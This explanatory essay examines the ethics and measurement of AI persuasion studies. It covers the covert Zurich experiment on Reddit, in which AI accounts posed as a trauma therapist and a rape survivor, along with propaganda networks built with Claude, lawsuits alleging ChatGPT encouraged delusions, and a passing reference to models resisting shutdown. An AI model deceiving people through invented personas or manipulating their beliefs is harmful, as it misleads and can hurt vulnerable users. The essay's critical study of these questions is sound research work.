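Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, set out the conditions she would check in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*. They resemble the Common Rule's criteria for waiving consent, with one addition for research on communities:

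- The study involves only the kind of risk that people face in daily life.
- No alternative scientific method can answer the question.
- The expected knowledge is worth the loss of consent.
- The researchers tell participants as soon as possible, explain why they did not ask, and let them withdraw their data.
- Whoever has authority over the community agrees to the research.

Arguing with a stranger about teachers' pay is ordinary on Reddit, so a study limited to such topics could have met the condition on risk. Hurst thinks that posing as a trauma therapist probably disqualified this study. An abuse survivor might reveal painful memories to an account that claimed professional training, then discover that no therapist existed. Hurst also admits that, as a committee member, she might not have foreseen such personas. The researchers could have foreseen them more easily, since they wrote the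 instructions and read the output.

The researchers' review of the comments evidently did not screen out deception. A reviewer who looks only for dangerous conclusions can approve a comment that uses a false account of rape to support a harmless conclusion. The researchers defended the experiment by saying that none of the comments advocated harmful positions, but one comment argued that the "controlled demolition" theory of the 11 September attacks had some merit.

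The researchers had a reasonable argument that other methods could not replace their experiment. The moderators replied that OpenAI had already tested persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without involving unwitting users. That method is safe, but it cannot show whether the author of an old post would have changed their mind. Laboratory studies can measure whether people change their minds, but only among people who know they are being studied. Some version of the question does require unaware participants, but the experiment did not need to invent trauma, and the profiling turned out to add little.

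Medical researchers face a stricter standard when they deliberately infect healthy volunteers to test a vaccine. In *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*, Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025) propose that social scientists learn from the rules for these trials when they expose people to something harmful. Under one of these rules, researchers are expected to document failed attempts to use other methods. By that standard, the Zurich team would first have had to run a version of its experiment with participants' consent and explain what that version could not measure.

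Whether the knowledge gained justified the experiment depends partly on the quality of the design. Dominique Sprumont, who heads a research ethics commission in the Swiss canton of Vaud, told Swissinfo that "bad science is bad ethics." Christian Tarsney of the University of Texas at Austin told The Atlantic that laboratory experiments had already placed AI at the upper end of human persuasiveness. A field test could add an estimate of how far those results carry over to ordinary life, but the Zurich experiment was poorly suited to provide one.

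Some critics object to the deception itself, no matter what researchers learn from it. In The Week's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations*, Oxford ethicist Carissa Véliz said the study was based on manipulating and deceiving people who had not consented. In the same article, Matt Hodgkinson of the Directory of Open Access Journals accepted that deception can be justified in research but doubted that this case was reasonable.

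### The forum as a participant

The study most clearly failed the condition of community consent. Hurst compares the moderators to a school's administration, whose permission researchers would seek before approaching pupils. The moderators say they would have refused, but the researchers still needed to ask, because a consent requirement would mean little if researchers could ignore it whenever they expected a refusal.

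A forum can suffer harm even if no individual member does. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* quotes Sara Gilbert, research director at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, who asked whether people would still trust that they were not arguing with bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose without that trust. It also quotes a moderator, who said that manipulating members, rather than just observing data, was "a line we cannot accept being crossed".

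This harm is hard to weigh because fake accounts were probably already eroding the same trust, and the experiment may have added few bots to those on Reddit. But learning that a university team had run some of the bots gave users a new reason to be suspicious, including of researchers who ask permission.

Moderators can say whether a study breaks a forum's rules, but individual members may disagree with them about whether it is acceptable. In *Public attitudes towards social media field experiments* (Straub, Burton and colleagues, 2024), 499 American social media users judged four real field experiments and on average found them somewhat acceptable. When asked what determined their concern about such research, 38.3 percent rated participants' awareness of the study as extremely important, the highest share for any factor. The lowest was 11.2 percent, for the length of data collection.

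These respondents had signed up to Prolific and agreed to a survey, so they may be friendlier to research than the average Reddit user. The results still suggest that people do not reject field experiments in principle but want to know about them, and participants in a covert experiment learn of it only at the end.

### Debriefing people who never enrolled

Debriefing is harder in a covert experiment than in a laboratory study, where researchers have a list of participants and can keep them on the page until they have read a correction. In a covert experiment, the researchers may know only usernames. Some people will have closed their accounts, and others will ignore a message from a stranger who claims to have experimented on them. Sen and colleagues note that guidelines for internet research recognise these practical limits on debriefing in large or anonymous studies.

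The Zurich researchers intended to debrief users, and after the experiment they asked the moderators to help them announce it to the forum. The moderators pursued their complaint first, so users learned of the study almost six weeks after the moderators did, and up to five months after an AI had argued with them. The moderators then locked the comments from the 13 accounts that were still active but left them up for a time so users could read them in context. Users who had argued with accounts Reddit had already removed could not look up those comments in the same way.

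An announcement to a whole forum resembles a standard debrief, which often leaves false beliefs in place. Users learned that some comments came from an AI, but many would have had to search their own history to find out whether it had written to them. In a specific debrief, the researchers would have privately sent each recipient the AI's comment, explained that the person it described did not exist, and corrected any false facts. They had a record of every comment and its recipient, so they could have prepared about a thousand such messages without much difficulty.

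Such a message would still have missed people who read a thread without replying. The AI may have persuaded them too, but they left no username through which to contact them. The best available remedy is to post the correction publicly below each comment, where later readers will see it. This fails when the original post is gone, as more than half of the posts in the study were.

Hurst's condition also includes letting people withdraw their data. Researchers can easily offer this by private message, but the success rate would fall if the authors the AI had persuaded were the most likely to withdraw. Researchers can reduce this problem by reporting how many people in each experimental group withdrew.

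A private debrief could also have improved the measurement if the researchers had used it to ask authors whether they still held their new view. Authors would no longer have been unaware of the AI when they answered, but their answers would have shown whether the change lasted after they learned that an AI had caused it.

### Field tests with consent

Researchers can make a consented study feel much more like ordinary life. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel* (2026), a study of trust in AI assistants, participants installed a browser extension and were led to believe they were using its AI features on a live Reddit page. In fact, AI models had written the post summary, the comments and the assistant's output in advance, and the research team had checked them. The extension displayed this material on the participant's own computer. Anything participants wrote went only to the researchers,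 so no other Reddit user could see it or be misled by it. Lehigh University's review board approved the study.

A persuasion experiment could use the same method. The extension might insert an AI's reply into a discussion under a fictional username, then ask for the participant's opinion on the topic some days later. Participants would know that they were in a study, but not that the reply was part of it. If they kept the extension for several weeks and saw persuasive replies only occasionally, they would probably think about the study less as time passed. The awareness term would shrink, though researchers could not be sure it had reached zero. Researchers would also have to debrief participants about each reply and use only personas that a review board considers harmless.

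The other option is to ask the community for permission. The moderators of r/ChangeMyView have worked with researchers before, and one told Retraction Watch that they are "very happy to provide data and aid", especially to those who approach them first. They would not have accepted undisclosed AI comments, but another forum might, on agreed terms. Its moderators could announce that some accounts will be AI-run for the next three months, let members exclude themselves, and ban personas that claim trauma or professional expertise. At the end, the researchers would identify every AI comment. Members would have agreed in general to being deceived, without knowing which accounts were AI-run, much as participants do in a laboratory study with authorised deception.

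This arrangement would also let researchers fix the Zurich study's main scientific faults. They could randomly assign posts to receive a reply from an AI, a reply from a recruited person or no extra reply, then ask the people who posted for their opinions. Moderators could save copies of posts so that any later deleted would still be included in the results.

The announcement would make some users warier, and those who most disliked the idea would leave or opt out. But such wariness may already be common. In the survey by Straub and colleagues, 66.3 percent of users thought academics had created fake accounts for research. Researchers could estimate how much the announcement mattered by comparing how often human comments earned deltas before and after it. If that rate hardly changed, that would be some evidence that users were still reading replies much as before.

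## What remains unmeasured and which way the estimates err

Whether an estimate of AI persuasion is too high or too low depends on the people and the time period it is applied to. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, conspiracy belief rose by 13.6 points. That is a good estimate for American adults who are unsure about a conspiracy theory, a few minutes after a conversation they were paid to have. It is probably too high for the same adults six months later, and it may be too low for a lonely teenager who has talked with the same chatbot every night for months.

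### How long an uncorrected belief lasts

A rating taken straight after one conversation with an AI greatly overstates the AI's effect on people's policy views months later. About two-fifths of the effect remained after a month in the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found that only about 14 percent remained after five to ten months, and that the human persuaders' effect had shrunk even more, to a level that could be due to chance. The same team gave people from its fundraising experiment a new £1 about four and a half months later, and those who had talked with the AI no longer gave detectably more to charity.

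False beliefs might fade at a different rate. The best evidence comes from the robbery study by Chan and colleagues, in which about 64 percent of the chatbot's effect on false memories remained after a week without correction. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) also provides some evidence. An AI tutor at first corrected myths better than a textbook, but its lead had shrunk two months later. Both groups still held more accurate beliefs than a control group.

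Researchers could measure how long a false belief lasts by delaying the debriefing for everyone, or by temporarily withholding the correction from a randomly chosen group.

| Time | Immediate correction | Delayed debriefing | Correction withheld at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | Rate belief | Rate belief | Rate belief |
| Just after it | Rate belief, then correct everyone | Rate belief | Rate belief, then correct a random half |
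| One week later | Rate belief | Rate belief, then correct everyone | Rate belief, then correct the other half |
| What the last rating shows | How well the correction lasts | How well the false belief lasts | Both |

All three designs need a control group that never hears the false claim, because answers can drift on their own, as they did in the robbery study.

Randomly withholding the correction from some participants leaves fewer people misinformed than delaying it for everyone, although it sounds harsher because the researchers knowingly treat some participants worse. If 1,000 people hear a false claim, delaying the correction by a week for all of them adds up to 7,000 person-days without a correction. Withholding it from half of them for that week reduces the total to 3,500. Withholding it from only 200 reduces the total to 1,400, and the margin of error for the comparison between corrected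 and uncorrected people is just a quarter larger than with an even split. Researchers have no scientific reason to withhold the correction permanently, because it cannot affect a rating they have already taken.

Participants who don't come back are another problem with both designs. Chan and colleagues lost only six of their 200 participants between sessions, but Greene and Murphy's follow-up reached little more than a third of the original sample. Researchers can reduce this problem by sending everyone the correction on a fixed date, whether or not they answer the second survey.

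The American Psychological Association's ethics code can permit a week's delay before debriefing. *Honesty in Human Subject Research* raises the more basic objection that people cannot consent to a deception after it has happened. On that view, even an immediate debriefing does not undo the dishonesty. Authorised deception partly answers the objection, because participants agree beforehand that they may be deceived.

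Neither design suits a false claim about a vaccine, or about a candidate in the week before an election, because participants might act on it before they learn the truth. Researchers can safely leave people believing something false about an invented town, but how long that belief lasts matters less. For dangerous false beliefs, the immediate effect is probably larger than the lasting one, but nobody knows by how much.

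### People the studies leave out

Most persuasion experiments admit only adults, and many also require fluent English and a pass on several attention checks. Costello and colleagues found no reliable link between adults' age and how far the AI moved them. That is a reason not to assume teenagers are easier to persuade, but it is weak evidence about anyone under 18, so it is uncertain whether estimates from adults are too high or too low for minors. A study that misled children would also be harder to justify, because they seem to hold on to false memories more stubbornly than adults do after a debriefing.

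The estimates are more likely to be too low for people in crisis. Someone who is frightened or has not slept for days may be less able to question what a chatbot tells them, and is less likely to sign up for a survey and pass its attention checks. Akbulut and colleagues list vulnerable people, mental health, companionship and romance among the subjects their manipulation studies did not cover. No experiment has tested how far an AI can push someone in crisis towards harm, so the view that the estimates are too low for this group is based only on plausibility.

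The conspiracy experiments admitted only people with ratings between 25 and 75, which excluded firm believers and sceptics. Believers' ratings can rise only a little, though an AI might still make believers more willing to act. Sceptics' ratings have much more room to rise. On ordinary policy questions, *AI out-persuades expert humans* reports that 48 percent of initial opponents supported the policy after talking with the AI. But someone can change sides on a policy without accepting anything absurd, so the result may not apply to a person who thinks a conspiracy theory is ridiculous.

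The participants Costello and colleagues admitted also varied widely in how much an AI could sway them. For each participant, the researchers estimated how much belief in the theory would differ depending on whether an AI argued for or against it. The difference averaged 17.5 points in the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 in the most movable. If people who started with similar beliefs can differ that much, the average for one group is a poor guide to another.

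### A bounding example

A study that admits only part of the population still puts some limits on the average for everyone. Suppose, with invented shares, that 30 percent of adults are unsure about a conspiracy theory and that the 13.6-point rise is exactly right for them. Another 35 percent are sceptics, who rate the theory 10 on average, and 35 percent are believers, who rate it 90. If r is the average change among the sceptics and believers together, the average change in the whole population is:

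0.3 × 13.6 + 0.7 × r = 4.1 + 0.7r

Ratings run from 0 to 100, so the sceptics' average can change by between −10 and +90, and the believers' by between −90 and +10. The two groups are equal in size, so r must lie between −50 and +50. Further assumptions narrow this range.

| Assumption about sceptics and believers | Lowest population average | Highest population average |
|---|---|---|
| Any change the scale allows | −31 | +39 |
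| Neither group moves away from the theory on average | +4 | +39 |
| In addition, sceptics rise by no more than 20 points | +4 | +15 |

Without any assumption, the experiment does not show whether the AI would raise or lower belief in the population as a whole. Under the strictest assumption, 13.6 is near the top of the range, so applying it to everyone would probably overstate the effect.

A larger sample of unsure people would not narrow the range, because its width is the share of people left out multiplied by the width of the range for r (0.7 × 100 = 70 points in the first row). Researchers can narrow it only by admitting more kinds of people or by justifying an assumption that narrows the range for r. They cannot ethically test some groups directly, so for those groups they must rely on an assumption.

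### Acts that cannot be undone

Experiments on false claims mostly measure beliefs, so they can overstate how much people's behaviour changes. In the fourth experiment by Costello and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 23.2 points by arguing that the theory was true. The proportion of participants who said they would publicly share a post supporting the theory rose by only 8.8 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. Grok 4 produced a similar gap. Conversations that argued against the theory had a much larger effect on sharing, reducing the proportion who said they would post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points across the four models.

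Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. That restraint would not apply to a private act, such as skipping a pill. The sharing result is therefore a reason to expect belief ratings to overstate the effect on public acts, but it is weak evidence about private ones.

Whether persuasion fades matters less when it leads to an act that cannot be undone. A voter who changes her mind on the way to the polling station casts the same ballot whether her new opinion lasts a day or ten years, and a man who sends his savings to a fraudster may regret it within the hour but be unable to get the money back. The immediate effect is what matters in such cases, so a follow-up months later would underestimate the AI's influence. But high stakes could make people either harder or easier to persuade than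 they are in experiments with small bonuses, so it is unclear whether estimates for irreversible acts are too high or too low overall.

### Months with the same chatbot

Most AI persuasion experiments measure the effect of a single conversation, but many people use the same chatbot for months, and its effects could build up. Hackenburg and colleagues found that roughly 40 percent of a shift survived a month. If that share holds for any shift, and someone has one conversation a month that moves them by 10 points, the total shift just after each conversation approaches 10 / (1 − 0.4), or about 17 points.

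If the shift fades at a steady rate and 40 percent of it remains after a month, about 80 percent remains after a week, because 0.8⁴ is 0.41. With one conversation a week, each adding 10 points, the total approaches 10 / (1 − 0.8), or 50 points. This assumes that every conversation works as well as the one before, which is unlikely, because people get closer to the end of the scale and may tire of the subject. Still, a modest effect that mostly fades within a month could become large through repetition.

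The evidence is mixed on whether later conversations persuade people as well as earlier ones. In the quiz experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, people followed the AI's wrong answers less often as the quiz went on. Costello and colleagues found that frequent users of AI were harder to persuade in either direction, while people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade. Someone attached to a companion chatbot probably uses AI often and also trusts it.

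For someone who talks with an AI repeatedly, estimates from a single conversation are more likely too low than too high. Ethics only partly explains why nobody has measured the effect of repeated conversations. A review board could approve a study lasting several months on a harmless topic after an ordinary review, which would at least show whether the effect grows or levels off.

### Stronger or weaker outside the laboratory

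AI probably persuades better in ordinary life than in experiments. People have not just read a consent form telling them to expect false or persuasive content. They may trust an assistant that has been right before about their taxes or their child's rash, and a propagandist can hide that an AI is involved. People also may not notice false claims. In *AI out-persuades expert humans*, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants felt that their partner had made things up.

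The reasons to think the estimates are too high are at least as strong. Participants spent a median of 14 minutes on each policy conversation, and few people would give a stranger's political argument that long without being paid. Suppose a campaign invites 100,000 people to chat with its AI, 3,000 of them finish a conversation, and each of those moves by 13 points. The experimental estimate would be correct for those 3,000, but the average shift among everyone invited would be 0.39 points, less than a thirtieth of that estimate.

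Competing messages reduce the effect further. If both sides in an election have equally good AI, much of the persuasion may cancel out. An AI may also replace a human who would have persuaded people anyway. In *AI out-persuades expert humans*, professional canvassers moved people by 6.9 points and the AI moved them by 5.9 more. A campaign that replaced its canvassers with the AI would therefore gain 5.9 points per conversation, less than half of the AI's full effect of 12.8 points.

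These arguments concern different quantities, so they conflict less than they seem to. Laboratory estimates are probably too low for people who choose to talk at length with an AI they trust, and almost certainly too high for a campaign's effect on a whole electorate. Covert field experiments could test which way the estimates err, but the Zurich team's results on Reddit are success rates, which do not convert into points on a belief scale. Those rates range from about 7 to 18 percent, depending on how one treats deleted posts.

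### Evidence from outside experiments

AI companies publish reports on people who misuse their models for propaganda. These reports show what real propagandists try to do, including things no review board would approve, such as fake newsrooms and forged government documents. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French advertising agency that used Anthropic's model Claude to fill about 70 invented news sites. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of those Anthropic identified drew little visible response from real readers.

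Anthropic rates such operations on the Breakout Scale, developed at the Brookings Institution, which ranks them by how far their content spreads. The 70 news sites reached only Category Two, meaning their content appeared on several platforms but did not spread beyond the network's own accounts. A Russian operation in the Central African Republic reached Category Four because local news outlets carried its content and a radio station, set up in 2017 by the Russian mercenary group Wagner, broadcast it every day. The station contributed more to the difference in reach than anything Claude wrote.

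OpenAI's reports are similar. One describes a Russia-linked campaign with an elaborate website that OpenAI believes reached relatively small audiences. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) says that groups running these campaigns typically combine AI with older tools, such as websites and social media accounts.

These findings support the view that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they listen, but they are not evidence that AI persuades poorly. The Breakout Scale measures spread, and a post seen by 2,000 people could have changed 200 minds or none. Companies also stop operations before they mature. Anthropic, for example, says it disrupted the French network before it could build a real audience. The reports also include only operations that the companies detected and chose to disclose, so the most successful ones may be missing.

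Even the figures for reach can be false. The operators of a platform aimed at Malaysian voters ran about a thousand fake accounts, and their own dashboards recorded millions of views. Anthropic could not verify the numbers, and the platform was built to produce artificial views.

Lawsuits provide a different kind of evidence. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight state attorneys general sued in October. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the complaints allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and failed to discourage suicide, among other harms. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for different age groups.

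Such cases concern the people and the long conversations that experiments leave out. If courts obtain the chat records, they may show in detail how a chatbot responded to someone losing touch with reality, but they cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. *AI out-persuades expert humans* notes that hundreds of millions of people talk with chatbots each week. If 500 million people use one, and 1 in 10,000 of them would develop a serious delusion in a given year even without it, that is 50,000 people, many of whom would discuss the delusion with a chatbot.

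The lawsuits can therefore show that harm is possible in particular cases, but not how common it is. A company could learn more by checking whether signs of delusion in its users' conversations became rarer after it released a less agreeable model. It would have to allow for the new model changing how people talk as well as what they believe.

### How developers and regulators use the measurements

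In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added a critical capability level for manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out when a model needs extra protection. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the level concerns models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". Manipulation remains in version 3.1, which Google DeepMind published in April 2026.

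That definition does not specify how many points count as a substantial change. In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) still called the level exploratory and said its studies with human participants were the foundation for testing Gemini 3 Pro. The company therefore has to judge what a shift in a pretend investment implies about a high-stakes decision.

The safety report on Gemini 3 Pro relied partly on finding no significant increase in manipulative success over earlier models. Comparing models avoids some of the problem, but the result is less reassuring than it sounds, because laboratory conditions that weaken every effect also shrink the difference between models. If a 4-point gap in ordinary life becomes a 2-point gap in the experiment, researchers need about four times as many participants to detect it.

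In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the severe-risk categories it tracks under its Preparedness Framework. It now addresses persuasion in other ways, including by limiting political campaigning with its products and investigating influence operations. Those investigations can show who is misusing a model and how far the content spreads, but they are a poor way to measure how much it persuades.

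Developers who sign the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to assess several risks, including harmful manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the code, like the AI Act, defines such manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. Regulators will never receive experimental proof of significant harm, so they will have to decide how much evidence of a weaker kind is enough.

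The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concludes that AI content can be as persuasive as human writing in experiments, but that known use of AI for manipulation is not yet widespread. The second finding partly reflects how hard such use is to detect.

### Newer models than the studies tested

Published experiments with people lag behind the models the public uses. The conversations in *AI out-persuades expert humans* took place between October 2025 and May 2026, and the newest models tested included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. By the end of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had released more capable models. Google replaced Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro while Costello and colleagues were still collecting data for their fourth experiment.

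The delay probably makes the estimates too low for a model that does what a propagandist asks. In the second experiment by Costello and colleagues, the standard GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories by 11.9 points. In the fourth, Gemini raised it by 16.1 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Claude Opus 4.6 by 23.2. The comparison is rough because the later participants were about ten years younger on average and had longer conversations.

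Better safeguards can instead make existing estimates too high. When researchers told GPT-5.2 to argue for the conspiracy theory, it did so in only about a fifth of the conversations, and belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points on average. An estimate from GPT-4o would therefore be too high for GPT-5.2 with its safeguards in place.

Long follow-ups add to the delay. Researchers who wait ten months to see whether an effect lasts will report on a model at least ten months old. Developers can shorten the delay for immediate effects by running human studies before a release, when outsiders usually have no access to the model. For lasting effects, they can at best start the follow-up early and publish the results while people still use the model.
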